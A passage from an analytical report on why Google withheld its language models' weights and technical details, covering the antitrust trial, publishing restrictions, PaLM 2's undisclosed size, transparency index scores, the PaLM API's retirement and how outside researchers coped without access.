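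The third worry was about publishers. Websites let Google copy and index their pages largely because Google sends them visitors, and a chatbot that condenses many pages into one paragraph sends fewer. Google executives said internally that the company must use generative AI (AI that writes text or makes images) in search results without upsetting website owners, partly by including links to sources, according to a person familiar with the discussions. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of search, said publicly in February 2023 that Google had been "very careful" about this.

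Google was already experimenting with such a product. Elizabeth Reid, its vice president of search, told the newspaper behind the Fox Business article that Google had been demonstrating search tools with generated answers internally since early 2022, months before ChatGPT. The tools seemed most useful for questions with no single right answer. People who had used tools built on LaMDA said they sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist. Google therefore could have launched something, but these errors were a respectable reason not to.

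### The Justice Department's argument

In autumn 2023 the US Justice Department took Google to trial for illegally dominating online search. Most of the case was about Google's payments, $26 billion in 2021, to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. But the government also argued that Google had been far ahead in generative AI and had held it back for fear of losing its search monopoly (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, Bloomberg).

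The government's lawyers had a legal reason to make this argument. To win, they had to show that Google had harmed consumers, and deliberately delaying a useful technology would count as harm. Similar arguments had worked in the case that broke up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s.

They used documents and testimony to show that Google had long had the people and technology to answer searches with generative AI. Their main evidence of motive was how quickly Google acted once Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing became public. They said Google then stopped hesitating and issued an internal "code red" to put generative AI into all its major products. Bard opened to the public within a few months.

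Google's executives agreed that the company had moved slowly but said this was because the technology could harm people. Raghavan testified that they had thought it "not quite yet responsible to put that technology out in front of users", because of false and toxic answers. Pandu Nayak, Google's top executive for search quality, said it would be risky for anyone to hand a whole search engine over to such systems. He said Google had used machine learning in search since 2015 but kept tight control over it.

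Alba and Nylen point out that this modesty contradicted what Google said about its AI almost everywhere else. Raghavan told the court that people had come to expect magic from language models and that the magic wasn't quite there yet. The same week, Pichai told investors that the company was excited and confident about AI. Both men had obvious reasons to tell their audiences what they did, so neither statement is very good evidence of what Google believed in 2021.

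The two sides agreed that Google had the technology and kept it from the public, but they disagreed about why. Google's speed after Microsoft's announcement is consistent with both explanations. A company protecting its search revenue would have hurried once a competitor threatened to take that revenue anyway, and one protecting its reputation might also have hurried because people were by then used to ChatGPT's mistakes. The speed does show that Google could have launched a chatbot sooner if it had been willing to accept the faults, as its paper about LaMDA a year earlier had already suggested.

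The evidence would be stronger if Alba and Nylen described executives refusing to launch a chatbot because Google would lose advertising, but they don't. The closest they come is the employees' report that executives feared public demos could hurt search advertising, and that fear seems to have been about an embarrassing chatbot, not a popular one.

Google was citing safety before the trial and before ChatGPT came out, so it did not invent this explanation for the trial or to excuse falling behind OpenAI. It gave safety as its reason for withholding the Meena demo in January 2020. Fortune (2023) also quotes an interview that Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research executive at Google, gave about four weeks before ChatGPT came out. He said Google did not want to let people produce material in bulk "without any controls", and that it would be irresponsible for Google to lead the way in this. The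 timing of these statements doesn't prove that safety was the real reason.

By the time of the trial, Google had added generated answers to search only in the United States, India and Japan, and only for people who opted in. The answers came with a warning about their limitations, and several million Americans had tried them. Either caution about errors or reluctance to disturb a page full of advertisements could explain the slow introduction.

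### What the court decided

Google lost the case in 2024. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which sets out the remedies, repeats the main conclusion: "Google is a monopolist, and it has acted as one to maintain its monopoly." It describes the violation as a set of agreements with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers that made Google the default search engine. These agreements kept competitors from gathering the searches and data they needed to improve. Google's defeat therefore doesn't mean the court accepted the government's argument about withheld AI.

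The opinion also notes that no witness at the 2023 trial testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines. This weakens the government's argument, because a company has less reason to suppress a technology that nobody expects to hurt it soon. The argument could still hold, because Google's witnesses had an interest in playing down the threat, and executives can worry about a danger that is ten years away. Alarm inside Google after ChatGPT's launch also suggests that somebody there took the threat seriously. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), an article about Google DeepMind, describes the "code red" as a response to fears for the core search business.

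By 2025 the threat was much easier to see. The court found that tens of millions of people were using chatbots such as ChatGPT to find information they would once have looked for with search engines, although chatbots were not yet close to replacing them. The first witness at the remedies hearing put generative AI "front and center" as a possible competitor to Google.

The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) asked the court to find that Google had used its position to "stifle emerging GenAI competition". This is one side's claim, and it appears in a part of the document about payments and special treatment for Google's partners. The claim is about keeping other companies' AI products away from users, so even if true, it would not show that Google had kept its own models private to protect search.

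The court banned Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant or its Gemini chatbot app, but let it keep paying partners for placement. It also ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search data. None of the main remedies requires Google to release a model or its weights.

### The February 2023 rule on research papers

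The clearest evidence of a commercial motive is Google's decision to delay publishing its research papers. In February 2023 Jeff Dean told Google's research division that staff would have to wait to share their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. From then on, Google would publish a paper only after it had turned the work into a product.

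The Post attributed this to two people with knowledge of the meeting, who spoke anonymously because the information was private. The rule was a large change for a department that Dean had run much like a university and that had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. It came too late to protect the Transformer, which Google had published in 2017 and which was probably the most valuable thing it had given its competitors.

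Dean and Noam Shazeer have since confirmed the general direction of the change on the record. In Patel's podcast interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, recorded after Shazeer returned to Google in 2024, Shazeer said that "these days we do publish a little less". Dean said Google might not publish work it considers "super critical". He said it puts some other techniques into products first and then decides whether to publish them, perhaps without every detail, and it publishes its other work openly.

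This is milder than the rule the Post described. Google may have relaxed the rule, or the two people at the meeting may have remembered it as stricter than it was. Dean said Google had often published its camera research only after launching a product that used it, and gave the example of a method for taking photographs in the dark with Pixel phones. So the 2023 rule may have extended an existing practice to language models.

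Dean's reported reason for holding back papers was competition, not safety. In April 2023, Pichai was still warning on American television that AI could do a lot of harm to society, while 11 current and former employees told the Washington Post that Google was reorganising itself to launch AI products quickly. Google could have believed both that AI was dangerous and that it must not fall behind. But if safety had been the main reason for holding back papers, it would have been odd to require that the work be turned into a product first.

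### Later limits at Google DeepMind

Google merged its Google Brain research group with DeepMind in 2023, and limits on publishing seem to have tightened afterwards. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of papers. Its sources were seven current and former scientists there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

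ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others completely, including papers that contained sensitive information about Google's Gemini models. One scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and for some people it was a direct reason to leave. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

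Some of the blocked papers compared Gemini unfavorably with other companies' models and contained nothing that a competitor could copy. In other cases DeepMind stopped researchers from publishing weaknesses in competitors' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. These decisions seem to have protected the company's image and relationships more than its inventions. Commercial value and reputation are therefore hard to separate in the decisions about papers, as they were in the executives' remarks about LaMDA.

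Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, so readily under the new rules. Her company builds tools for scientific research, so it stands to gain from open publication.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind was in another dispute, over employment contracts. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* reported that some employees were challenging clauses that restrict them for life from criticising the company. Google said it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed new employees' contracts, but the employees want it to change the older contracts too. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes growing frustration among staff in London. Because the dispute is about what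 employees may say, it offers little evidence about research papers and none about weights.

### The "No Moat" memo

In early May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it said was a leaked internal Google memo. People often call it the "No Moat" memo, where a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. It attracted attention because it discussed open models directly, unlike the reported remarks of Google's executives.

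Slashdot readers discussing the Post's article that week summarised and debated the memo. One wrote that Google had wanted a secret ingredient that would let it dominate the field, but that outsiders advanced faster than Google ever imagined after LLaMA, a language model from Meta, leaked at the beginning of March. Within two months, they had got it running on phones and were training their own versions in a few hours. Another reader concluded that Google should have opened up its work and let outsiders build on it.

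Others disagreed. One said the memo read "like fan fiction" and asked whether anyone had verified it. The same reader pointed out that people fit such models onto small machines by storing each weight in only four bits, which loses information and makes the model worse. Another replied that only big companies can afford progress in AI. These are comments by strangers on a website, so they are a poor guide to how people inside Google received the memo.

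If the argument is right, withholding weights soon loses most of its commercial value, because free models catch up. The argument was probably more accurate for small models than for large ones. Google's own open Flan models came close to the middle-sized Flan-PaLM in performance, but not to the largest. Even if the memo is genuine, it shows only that someone at Google argued for openness, since the company kept withholding its strongest models.

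### What Dean and Shazeer say in retrospect

Dean told Patel that Google had judged its early chatbots as if they were search engines. A search engine should ideally be right every time, and the chatbots often made things up. They also said offensive things, and Google wanted to reduce this before releasing them. This agrees with Raghavan's testimony. Dean also said, though Raghavan was not reported as saying so, that Google hadn't appreciated how useful a chatbot could be for jobs nobody would give a search engine, such as writing a note to a vet or summarising a text.

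If Dean is right, Google partly misjudged what people wanted. This would weaken the Justice Department's argument, because executives who saw little use for chatbots would have had less reason to fear that chatbots would replace search. It would also help explain why Google was slow to release a chatbot even though, as Dean recalled, many employees stuck at home during the pandemic liked to chat with Meena over lunch.

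However, Fox Business reported that Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas predicted to colleagues at the time that chatbots like theirs would revolutionise the way people searched the internet. Executives may have heard this and not believed it, since enthusiastic researchers make a lot of predictions, or they may have believed it and seen a threat. Dean's version also suits Google, because he admits only to a lack of imagination while the company was still defending itself in an antitrust case.

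Dean told Patel that the path Google took was not a bad one. He then asked himself whether Google would have liked to release the chatbot earlier, and answered "Maybe". Pichai had made a similar case in a February 2023 email to employees, writing that some of Google's most successful products were not first to market but earned people's trust over time.

Shazeer had more reason to complain, since he had left Google over its refusal to launch the chatbot, but in the interview he sounded relaxed about the past. Patel asked whether Google should have kept the Transformer to itself, given how much money other companies had made from it. Shazeer answered that Google probably needed to see what those companies did to recognize the size of the opportunity, and that he was glad the Transformer had spread because AI was so far from a "fixed pie". This is an argument for publishing ideas even when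 competitors benefit, but Shazeer, who was then helping to lead the Gemini project, didn't extend it to Gemini's weights.

Nolan reports that Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026 and that news of Dean's departure followed in August. In the same article, a DeepMind engineer says that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, and so neglected coding. Search was evidently still shaping Google's AI strategy, but by then protecting it meant improving a chatbot as fast as possible. The engineer does not discuss Google's reasons for holding one back in 2021.

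### How far this evidence applies to weights

If Google was protecting search, it had more reason to withhold LaMDA's weights than to withhold a demo. Google could limit or close a demo, but a competitor with the weights could have used them to build a rival to Google Search, and Google could only have sued.

Google could have protected search advertising with a licence that allowed research and prohibited commercial use. Large companies' lawyers would have made them comply, and researchers would still have had access to the weights. The leak of LLaMA suggests that such restrictions don't hold for long, but it happened only in March 2023, and a licence still binds people who get the file from someone else, at least in principle. The threat to search is therefore a good reason for not releasing Google's best models to everyone, but a weaker reason for refusing all outside researchers.

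The threat also varied by model. Meena was too small and too unreliable to replace a search engine, and Facebook published the weights of a similar chatbot three months later, so keeping Meena's weights private did little to protect Google's income. The business argument is more plausible for LaMDA, which could look things up and cite its sources, and for the largest PaLM, which was far better than anything competitors could download from Google. It is weak for the smallest PaLM, which did about as well as UL2 on some tests.

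Dean's rule about papers came too late to explain any of these cases. Google published detailed papers about Meena, LaMDA and PaLM between 2020 and 2022, so it was evidently not very worried then about what competitors could learn from them. It could still have worried about weights, because a competitor that reads a paper learns what to try but still has to do the months of work on data and training that produced the weights. But that difference matters most to a company that can't afford to train such a model. OpenAI, the competitor Dean had in mind, could train its own, and may have had more use for Google's ideas than for its weights.

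The rule did not end the release of open weights either. Google released the weights of Flan-UL2 in early 2023, at about the time Dean was telling researchers to hold back their papers. The PaLM API terms of May 2023 are a more direct sign of a commercial interest in weights, since they banned customers from extracting the models' weights or building competing models.

Some of the safety concerns executives raised apply more to releasing weights than to releasing products. Ghahramani objected to letting people produce material in bulk without controls, and Google could have kept controls on its own chatbot but not on downloaded weights. But he was talking about access in general, and there is no sign that he had downloads in mind.

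## PaLM 2: a 2023 product whose size and training data were also withheld

Google announced PaLM 2 on 10 May 2023 and immediately put it into its products, where a great many people could use it. It disclosed much less about the model than it had about the original PaLM a year earlier, omitting the parameter count and the amount of training text. Google had given outsiders no way to use the original PaLM, and it kept the weights of both models private. Most of the evidence in this section is about withholding information, because Google made a quite different decision about how much to disclose for Meena, LaMDA and PaLM.

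### The launch in May 2023

*Introducing PaLM 2* (Ghahramani, 2023) listed four sizes of the model, from smallest to largest: Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn. Gecko was light enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. More than 25 new Google products and features used PaLM 2. It helped people write in Gmail and Google Docs, and it let Google offer Bard in more languages. Google also had a version for medicine, Med-PaLM 2, and one for security, Sec-PaLM, which explained what suspicious scripts do.

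Developers could sign up to use PaLM 2 through the PaLM API, and businesses could use it through Vertex AI. Google was more careful with Med-PaLM 2, planning to let a small group of cloud customers try it that summer to find out which uses were safe and helpful.

Six months before PaLM 2's launch, Ghahramani had told an interviewer that it would be irresponsible for Google to lead the way in letting people produce material in bulk without controls. The launch doesn't quite contradict him, since OpenAI had already done so and Google still controlled all access to the model. But Google no longer kept its main language model from the public because of the risk of false or offensive output, so fear of an embarrassing demo explains very little of its decision to withhold PaLM 2's weights.

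The largest PaLM needed at least 14 of the best chips on the market. Gecko could run on a phone, but Google does not appear to have offered Gecko's weights for download either. This also weakens the argument that Google's models were too big to be worth releasing.

### What Google disclosed about PaLM and PaLM 2

Google did publish a technical report on PaLM 2, but it left out most of the basic figures it had given for PaLM.

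| | PaLM (April 2022) | PaLM 2 (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the largest version | 540 billion | No figure, only "significantly smaller" than PaLM |
| Amount of training text | 780 billion tokens | No figure, only that it was significantly more than for PaLM |
| Sources of the text | Percentages for six kinds of text, such as books and social media conversations | Several kinds of text, such as web pages, scientific papers and code, without percentages |
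| Hardware for training | 6,144 TPU v4 chips | Nothing in the announcement |

The comparison with PaLM's size comes from a passage of the technical report that Willison (2023) quoted on his blog on launch day. Google also wrote there that the largest PaLM 2 took more computing to train than PaLM. The Decoder's *Google introduces PaLM 2 and confirms Project Gemini* noted that the model's size was missing.

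On its web page *PaLM 2*, Google credited the model's improvement over PaLM to three changes. One was compute-optimal scaling, which means increasing a model's size and the amount of training text in proportion, rather than training a very large model on comparatively little text. The others were a more varied and multilingual mixture of training text, and an improved architecture that Google trained on several kinds of task. The page gave no figures for any of the three.

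Without figures for PaLM 2's size and training data, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. A researcher who knows that one model was trained on five times as much text as another can at least ask whether the extra text explains its better scores. With PaLM 2, readers had to accept Google's explanation or leave the question open.

### The figures CNBC reported

About a week after the launch, CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) reported that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of text, citing internal documents seen by its reporters. If that is right, PaLM 2 had 37% fewer parameters than the largest PaLM and was trained on 4.6 times as much text. The article doesn't specify which of the four PaLM 2 sizes the parameter count belongs to, but it is presumably the largest.

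Google declined to comment, and it does not appear to have confirmed the figures since. They do fit what it had already disclosed. By the same estimate as for PaLM, training would have taken:

6 × 340 billion parameters × 3.6 trillion tokens ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is almost three times the total for PaLM, which agrees with Google's statement that the new model was smaller but took more computing. The number of training tokens per parameter also rises, from about 1.4 to 10.6, as expected if Google had moved towards compute-optimal scaling. But many other combinations of parameter and token counts would also fit both observations.

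The total for PaLM 2 could be wrong, because someone may have confused words with tokens. According to CNBC, the documents put LaMDA's training text at 1.5 trillion tokens, whereas Google's own paper had given 1.56 trillion words. A word often takes more than one token, so the two figures shouldn't be nearly the same.

If the parameter count is right, PaLM 2 would have been much easier for outsiders to run than PaLM. At two bytes per weight, it would take up 680 gigabytes and fit on nine 80-gigabyte accelerators, instead of the 14 that PaLM needed. At one byte per weight, it would fit comfortably on a single server with eight of them. Size is therefore an even more doubtful reason for withholding PaLM 2's weights than it was for withholding PaLM's.

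### Whether Google gave a reason for its silence

Two months earlier, OpenAI had been more explicit about what it was withholding and why. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training computation, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It also acknowledged that transparency has scientific value, and planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh that value against these concerns.

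OpenAI did not explain how much each concern mattered, or how keeping a parameter count secret makes anyone safer. It may have meant that technical details help other developers build equally powerful models sooner, and perhaps less carefully. That worry is reasonable for training methods but harder to apply to a model's size.

Google gave no reason in its announcement or on the model's web page for withholding PaLM 2's size and training data. CNBC reported that Google and OpenAI attribute the lack of disclosure to the competitive nature of the business, but its article doesn't quote anyone at Google saying this. CNBC may have heard it from Google privately, or it may have applied OpenAI's published reason to both companies.

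Competition is still the most likely explanation. Three months before the launch, Jeff Dean reportedly told researchers to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. In the technical report, Google credited "meticulous data selection" with part of PaLM 2's improvement, so details of how it chose the data would have been very useful to a competitor. The parameter count was sensitive too, because it largely determines what a model costs to run. Anyone who knew it could have compared that cost with Google's prices and estimated its profit margin.

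Google may also have been worried about lawsuits. Artists were by then suing AI companies over copyrighted training material, and copyright owners can find their work more easily when a developer lists its sources. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) suggests both motives for closed developers in general, but gives no direct evidence of Google's.

Concerns about reputation and running costs don't explain why Google withheld PaLM 2's size and training data, though they could account for some of its caution about demos. Publishing a token count costs nothing and wouldn't offend anyone.

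Google plausibly withheld PaLM 2's weights partly for the same commercial reason, since the weights contain the results of the data and methods it was keeping secret. That reason can't be the whole explanation, because Google had also withheld PaLM's weights while publishing that model's size, data mixture and hardware.

### How PaLM 2 scored for transparency

Bommasani and colleagues, a group led from Stanford University, measured how much developers disclose about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. They scored the main model of each of ten companies, including Google's PaLM 2, on 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each.

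Two researchers independently answered every question, using only information that was public by 15 September 2023. They agreed 85% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had two weeks to object. Eight contested particular scores, but Google did not.

| Questions about | Points available | PaLM 2 | Average of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing | 32 | 6 | 7.2 |
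| The model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and who has access | 33 | 15 | 14.1 |
| Distribution and use, including terms of service and effects on society | 35 | 19 | 15.7 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 37 |

PaLM 2 came fifth. The three models with open weights scored between 47 and 54, and GPT-4 scored 48. OpenAI earned seven points for disclosing the resources behind its model, and Google earned six. OpenAI had announced that it was withholding these details, while Google had left them out without saying so.

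PaLM 2 earned no points for disclosing its size, the amount of text it was trained on, the hardware, the length of training, the carbon emissions or the instructions given to people who produced data for it. Google had published each of these for LaMDA, PaLM or both, so in 2022 it was evidently able to disclose such information and did not consider it too dangerous to publish.

Google and Meta were the only companies to earn points for testing their models for unintended harms, such as bias, in a way that outsiders could repeat. Google was more open than OpenAI on this subject, which makes it less likely that Google withheld other information to avoid criticism of the model's behaviour.

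The total of 40 is only a rough measure, because each question counts equally and a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of service as for revealing its model's size. PaLM 2 earned many of its points from the terms, privacy policies and help pages that come with a commercial product. The original PaLM would have missed most of those points in 2022, when nobody could use it, though Google had told researchers far more about how it was made than it did for PaLM 2.

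Two of the points Google lost concern access to models. One was for explaining how the company decides whether and how to release a model. Only Hugging Face earned it, so Google's silence about its reasons was normal for the industry. The other was for a clear procedure for outsiders to apply for access. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's weights but still earned this point because it had a form for researchers, published criteria and a stated waiting time of four to six weeks. Google could have offered something similar for PaLM 2 at little commercial risk.

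### Google's scores after PaLM 2

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) repeated the index's 100 questions, assessing Google on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from the family that replaced PaLM 2. It reports that the average score rose from 37 to 58 and that all eight developers in both editions improved, including Google. But companies now submitted their own reports and could include information they had never published, which accounts for much of the rise.

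Google's score fell by six points in the most recent edition, which judged it on Gemini 2.5. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) places Google in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36, so its score ended up close to PaLM 2's. The average for all companies dropped to 41. Only nine of the 100 questions were unchanged, and several had become stricter, which may explain part of the fall.

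By 2025, the secrecy that began with PaLM 2 had become normal. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Google and five other companies no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture. Google was also very late in publishing the technical report and model card for Gemini 2.5. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions that British lawmakers took this up because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

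The 2025 scores also show that companies that release their weights are not necessarily open in other ways. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their main models but scored 32 and 26, both lower than Google.

### The end of the PaLM API

Developers could use PaLM 2 through the public API for about 15 months. TechRadar's *The party is over for developers looking for AI freebies* reports that Google deprecated the API in February 2024, warning developers to stop relying on it, and later emailed them a closing date of 15 August. Google said in a notice that after that date nobody could prompt a PaLM model, tune a new one, or run one they had already tuned.

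Google gave business customers on Vertex AI a different timetable for PaLM's retirement. Google Cloud told customers that chat agents set to use the text-bison-001 model would switch to a Gemini model on 15 June 2024. Google scheduled the remaining PaLM service on Vertex AI to end that October.

Google's *Migrate from PaLM API to Gemini API* advised developers to check Gemini's responses, since they might differ from PaLM's. The safety setting categories had also changed. *Vertex AI の PaLM API から Gemini API に移行する*, Google Cloud's Japanese guide for business customers, says that Gemini did not provide the confidence score that PaLM's code-writing models had given with each answer.

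This was an inconvenience for most businesses, but it was worse for researchers. Suppose a team had measured in late 2023 how often PaLM 2 gave biased answers, and another team later doubted the result. The second team could reread any of the first team's saved answers and send the same prompts to Gemini, but a different result from Gemini wouldn't show that the first team had made a mistake. A study that relied on the confidence scores could not be repeated on Gemini even in that limited way. Anyone who had tuned a PaLM model lost access to the tuned model, because it existed only on Google's servers.

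Google handled the closure fairly well by the standards of the index, which had given it full marks for its policies on versions, changes and retirement. Six months' notice gives a company time to rewrite its software, but it doesn't help someone who wants to check an experiment two years later.

The closure also offers a limited test of the commercial explanation. Once Google stopped selling access to PaLM 2, it had no income from the model to protect and could have published the weights for the sake of past research, but it does not appear to have done so. Google may have feared that the weights would reveal data or methods it was still using in Gemini, or it may have seen too little benefit to justify the work of a release. Concern about misuse had presumably weakened by then, since stronger models were available to download.

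### Gemini and Gemma

Google now separates its open and closed models more clearly. It offers the largest Gemini models through its products and APIs and does not publish their weights. Since February 2024 it has released the weights of smaller models under the name Gemma. Google DeepMind's page *Gemma* describes them as "lightweight" and built from the same technology as Gemini. In November 2026, Gemma was the only family listed under "Open models" in the site's menu.

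Google has continued to add to the Gemma family. In June, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented a general-purpose model that works with more than text and runs on a laptop. In October, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026) announced a model that produces embeddings. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells react to drugs. The newest release, on 3 December, was a health model that *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) calls Google's most advanced open model for healthcare.

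People have downloaded Gemma models more than a billion times, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026). The number of users must be far smaller, since one person or company can download models many times.

This is much the same pattern as in 2022, when Google released Flan-T5 and withheld Flan-PaLM, but Google now builds its open models from the technology behind its best ones. It had withheld even the version of PaLM that would fit on a single GPU. Google could have released a small PaLM 2 model, most obviously Gecko, in May 2023, as it released Gemma nine months later.

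Open weights also let Google reach customers that an API can't serve. Dua and Schechter Vera recommend their model for work where privacy comes first, and Mohta and Golden suggest theirs for offline devices. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patients' records to Google can't use Gemini through an API, but it can run a Gemma model on its own computers. Google loses little by giving such a customer a small model, and it may later sell the hospital other services.

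In 2023, Google planned to show Med-PaLM 2 to a small group of cloud customers to learn which uses were safe. It now lets developers download MedGemma 2 and build clinical tools with it, although bad medical advice is still as dangerous and Google can't withdraw the copies. Google may have become more confident in its testing or more used to the risk, but the danger of a medical model was evidently not a permanent reason to keep its weights private.

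## How researchers responded

Until 2023, researchers outside Google could read about its largest language models but could rarely test them. Some used other companies' models instead, some built large models and released the weights, and others proposed ways for developers to share models with vetted researchers. Many of the problems they described came from having no access at all, so an API would have solved them even without the weights.

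### LaMDA and PaLM missing from Stanford's HELM tests

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University (2022) tested 30 language models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. Developers had previously picked their own tests, which made their scores hard to compare. Published results for each model covered, on average, only 17.9% of HELM's 16 main tasks, such as answering questions and summarising news. HELM raised that average to 96%.

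Ten of the models had open weights, and 17 were available through commercial APIs. The other three were closed to the public, but Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA let the team test them. The team had no access to LaMDA or PaLM, so the only Google models in the comparison were T5 and UL2, which anyone could download.

T5 and UL2 were poor substitutes for the models Google withheld. HELM usually put five solved examples in the prompt, but Google had not designed T5 to learn from examples in a prompt. Some tasks also required the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, which the team could not get from T5 or UL2. Flan-T5 might have done better, but it came out too close to HELM's publication to be included.

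In HELM, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model, winning more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons. The best open model was usually within five points of the best closed or API model, but the gap was wider on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge. Liang and colleagues warned that they had not tested PaLM, which they expected to be quite accurate. Open models may therefore have been further behind in 2022 than these results suggest.

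HELM's researchers didn't need PaLM's weights, since they only had to send the model prompts and score its output. They suggested that a developer could run such tests itself and return the results. This would have taken little computing time by Google's standards. Testing Meta's 175-billion-parameter model took 3,400 GPU-hours, so PaLM, with three times as many parameters, might have needed about 10,000, well under 1% of the chip-hours Google spent training it.

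This arrangement would also have avoided the main dangers of the other kinds of release, because no weights could leak and no member of the public could provoke harmful output from the model. It is unclear whether Google refused such a request or nobody arranged it. If Google did refuse, a more likely reason than these dangers is that it didn't want outsiders to rank PaLM against OpenAI's models.

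### Substitute models in Google's own papers

Closed models also made extra work for Google's researchers, who wanted other scientists to be able to check their results. One example is *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the technique of showing a model worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. Because outsiders couldn't run Google's LaMDA and PaLM models, the paper included the exact prompts and also reported experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3, which was available through a public API.

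The first version of the paper, in January 2022, reported results only for LaMDA. The researchers added PaLM in the second version, GPT-3 in the third, and UL2 and OpenAI's Codex in the fifth. In a statement on reproducibility, they acknowledged that two of the model families they used were not public. They had therefore printed every prompt, repeated the experiments on four sizes of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, and published the answers from the largest LaMDA model.

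These steps helped, but they didn't replace access to the models. The researchers had read 50 of LaMDA's correct answers to school maths problems and found that it reached only one through faulty reasoning. Readers could repeat that kind of check on the published answers, but they couldn't give LaMDA a new problem or reword an old one. The statement doesn't mention a similar file for PaLM, so readers had even less material to check for that model.

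The researchers found that writing out the reasoning made results worse for most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and helped only larger ones. GPT-3 was most useful for checking this finding, because anyone could test it on the model's four sizes. Google's researchers were therefore relying on a competitor's API for others to check their work.

Other papers that year had the same problem. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) gives results for UL2, GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM, and notes that the public could use only the first two. *Text and Patterns* (2022) also uses PaLM, but provides the outputs of GPT-3 and Codex and code that works with OpenAI's models.

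GPT-3 was only a temporary substitute because, as Michaelov and colleagues note, OpenAI has since retired the original models. Anyone with suitable hardware can still repeat the UL2 experiments.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Lack of access also limited a dispute about how language models improve as they grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at Google, argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that larger models have some abilities that smaller ones lack, and that nobody could predict these "emergent" abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, a developer may not know what a larger model can do, including anything dangerous, until after training it.

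Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, three researchers at Stanford, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a model must produce an answer of L tokens, and has probability p of getting each one right. If a marker gives credit only when the whole answer is right, and the errors are roughly independent, then:

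share of answers marked correct ≈ p^L

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

The first quantity stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, while the second falls steadily. The table shows this for five imaginary models, ordered from smallest to largest, that must each give a five-digit answer with one token per digit.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
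|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Each model is better than the last by the same amount, but someone who looks only at the middle column could conclude that the first two models can't do arithmetic and that the ability appears suddenly in the larger ones. A short test makes the illusion stronger, because a model that gets one answer in 1,000 right will probably score zero on 100 questions.

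Schaeffer and colleagues asked four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scores improved suddenly as the models got larger when each answer was marked right or wrong, but gradually when the researchers counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct it. When they asked more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

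Some researchers studying the effect of model size chose GPT-3 because anyone could query it. In March 2023, when they recorded which GPT-3 models were on OpenAI's API, Google was only beginning to offer selected developers a PaLM API. Google started with just one of the smaller versions of PaLM, so researchers could not use the API to compare models of different sizes.

For other companies' models, researchers had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language tasks. The tasks had 39 main scoring methods, but claims of emergence appeared under only four. More than 92% of the claims came from two methods, which gave full credit for choosing the right option or matching the correct answer exactly, and no credit otherwise.

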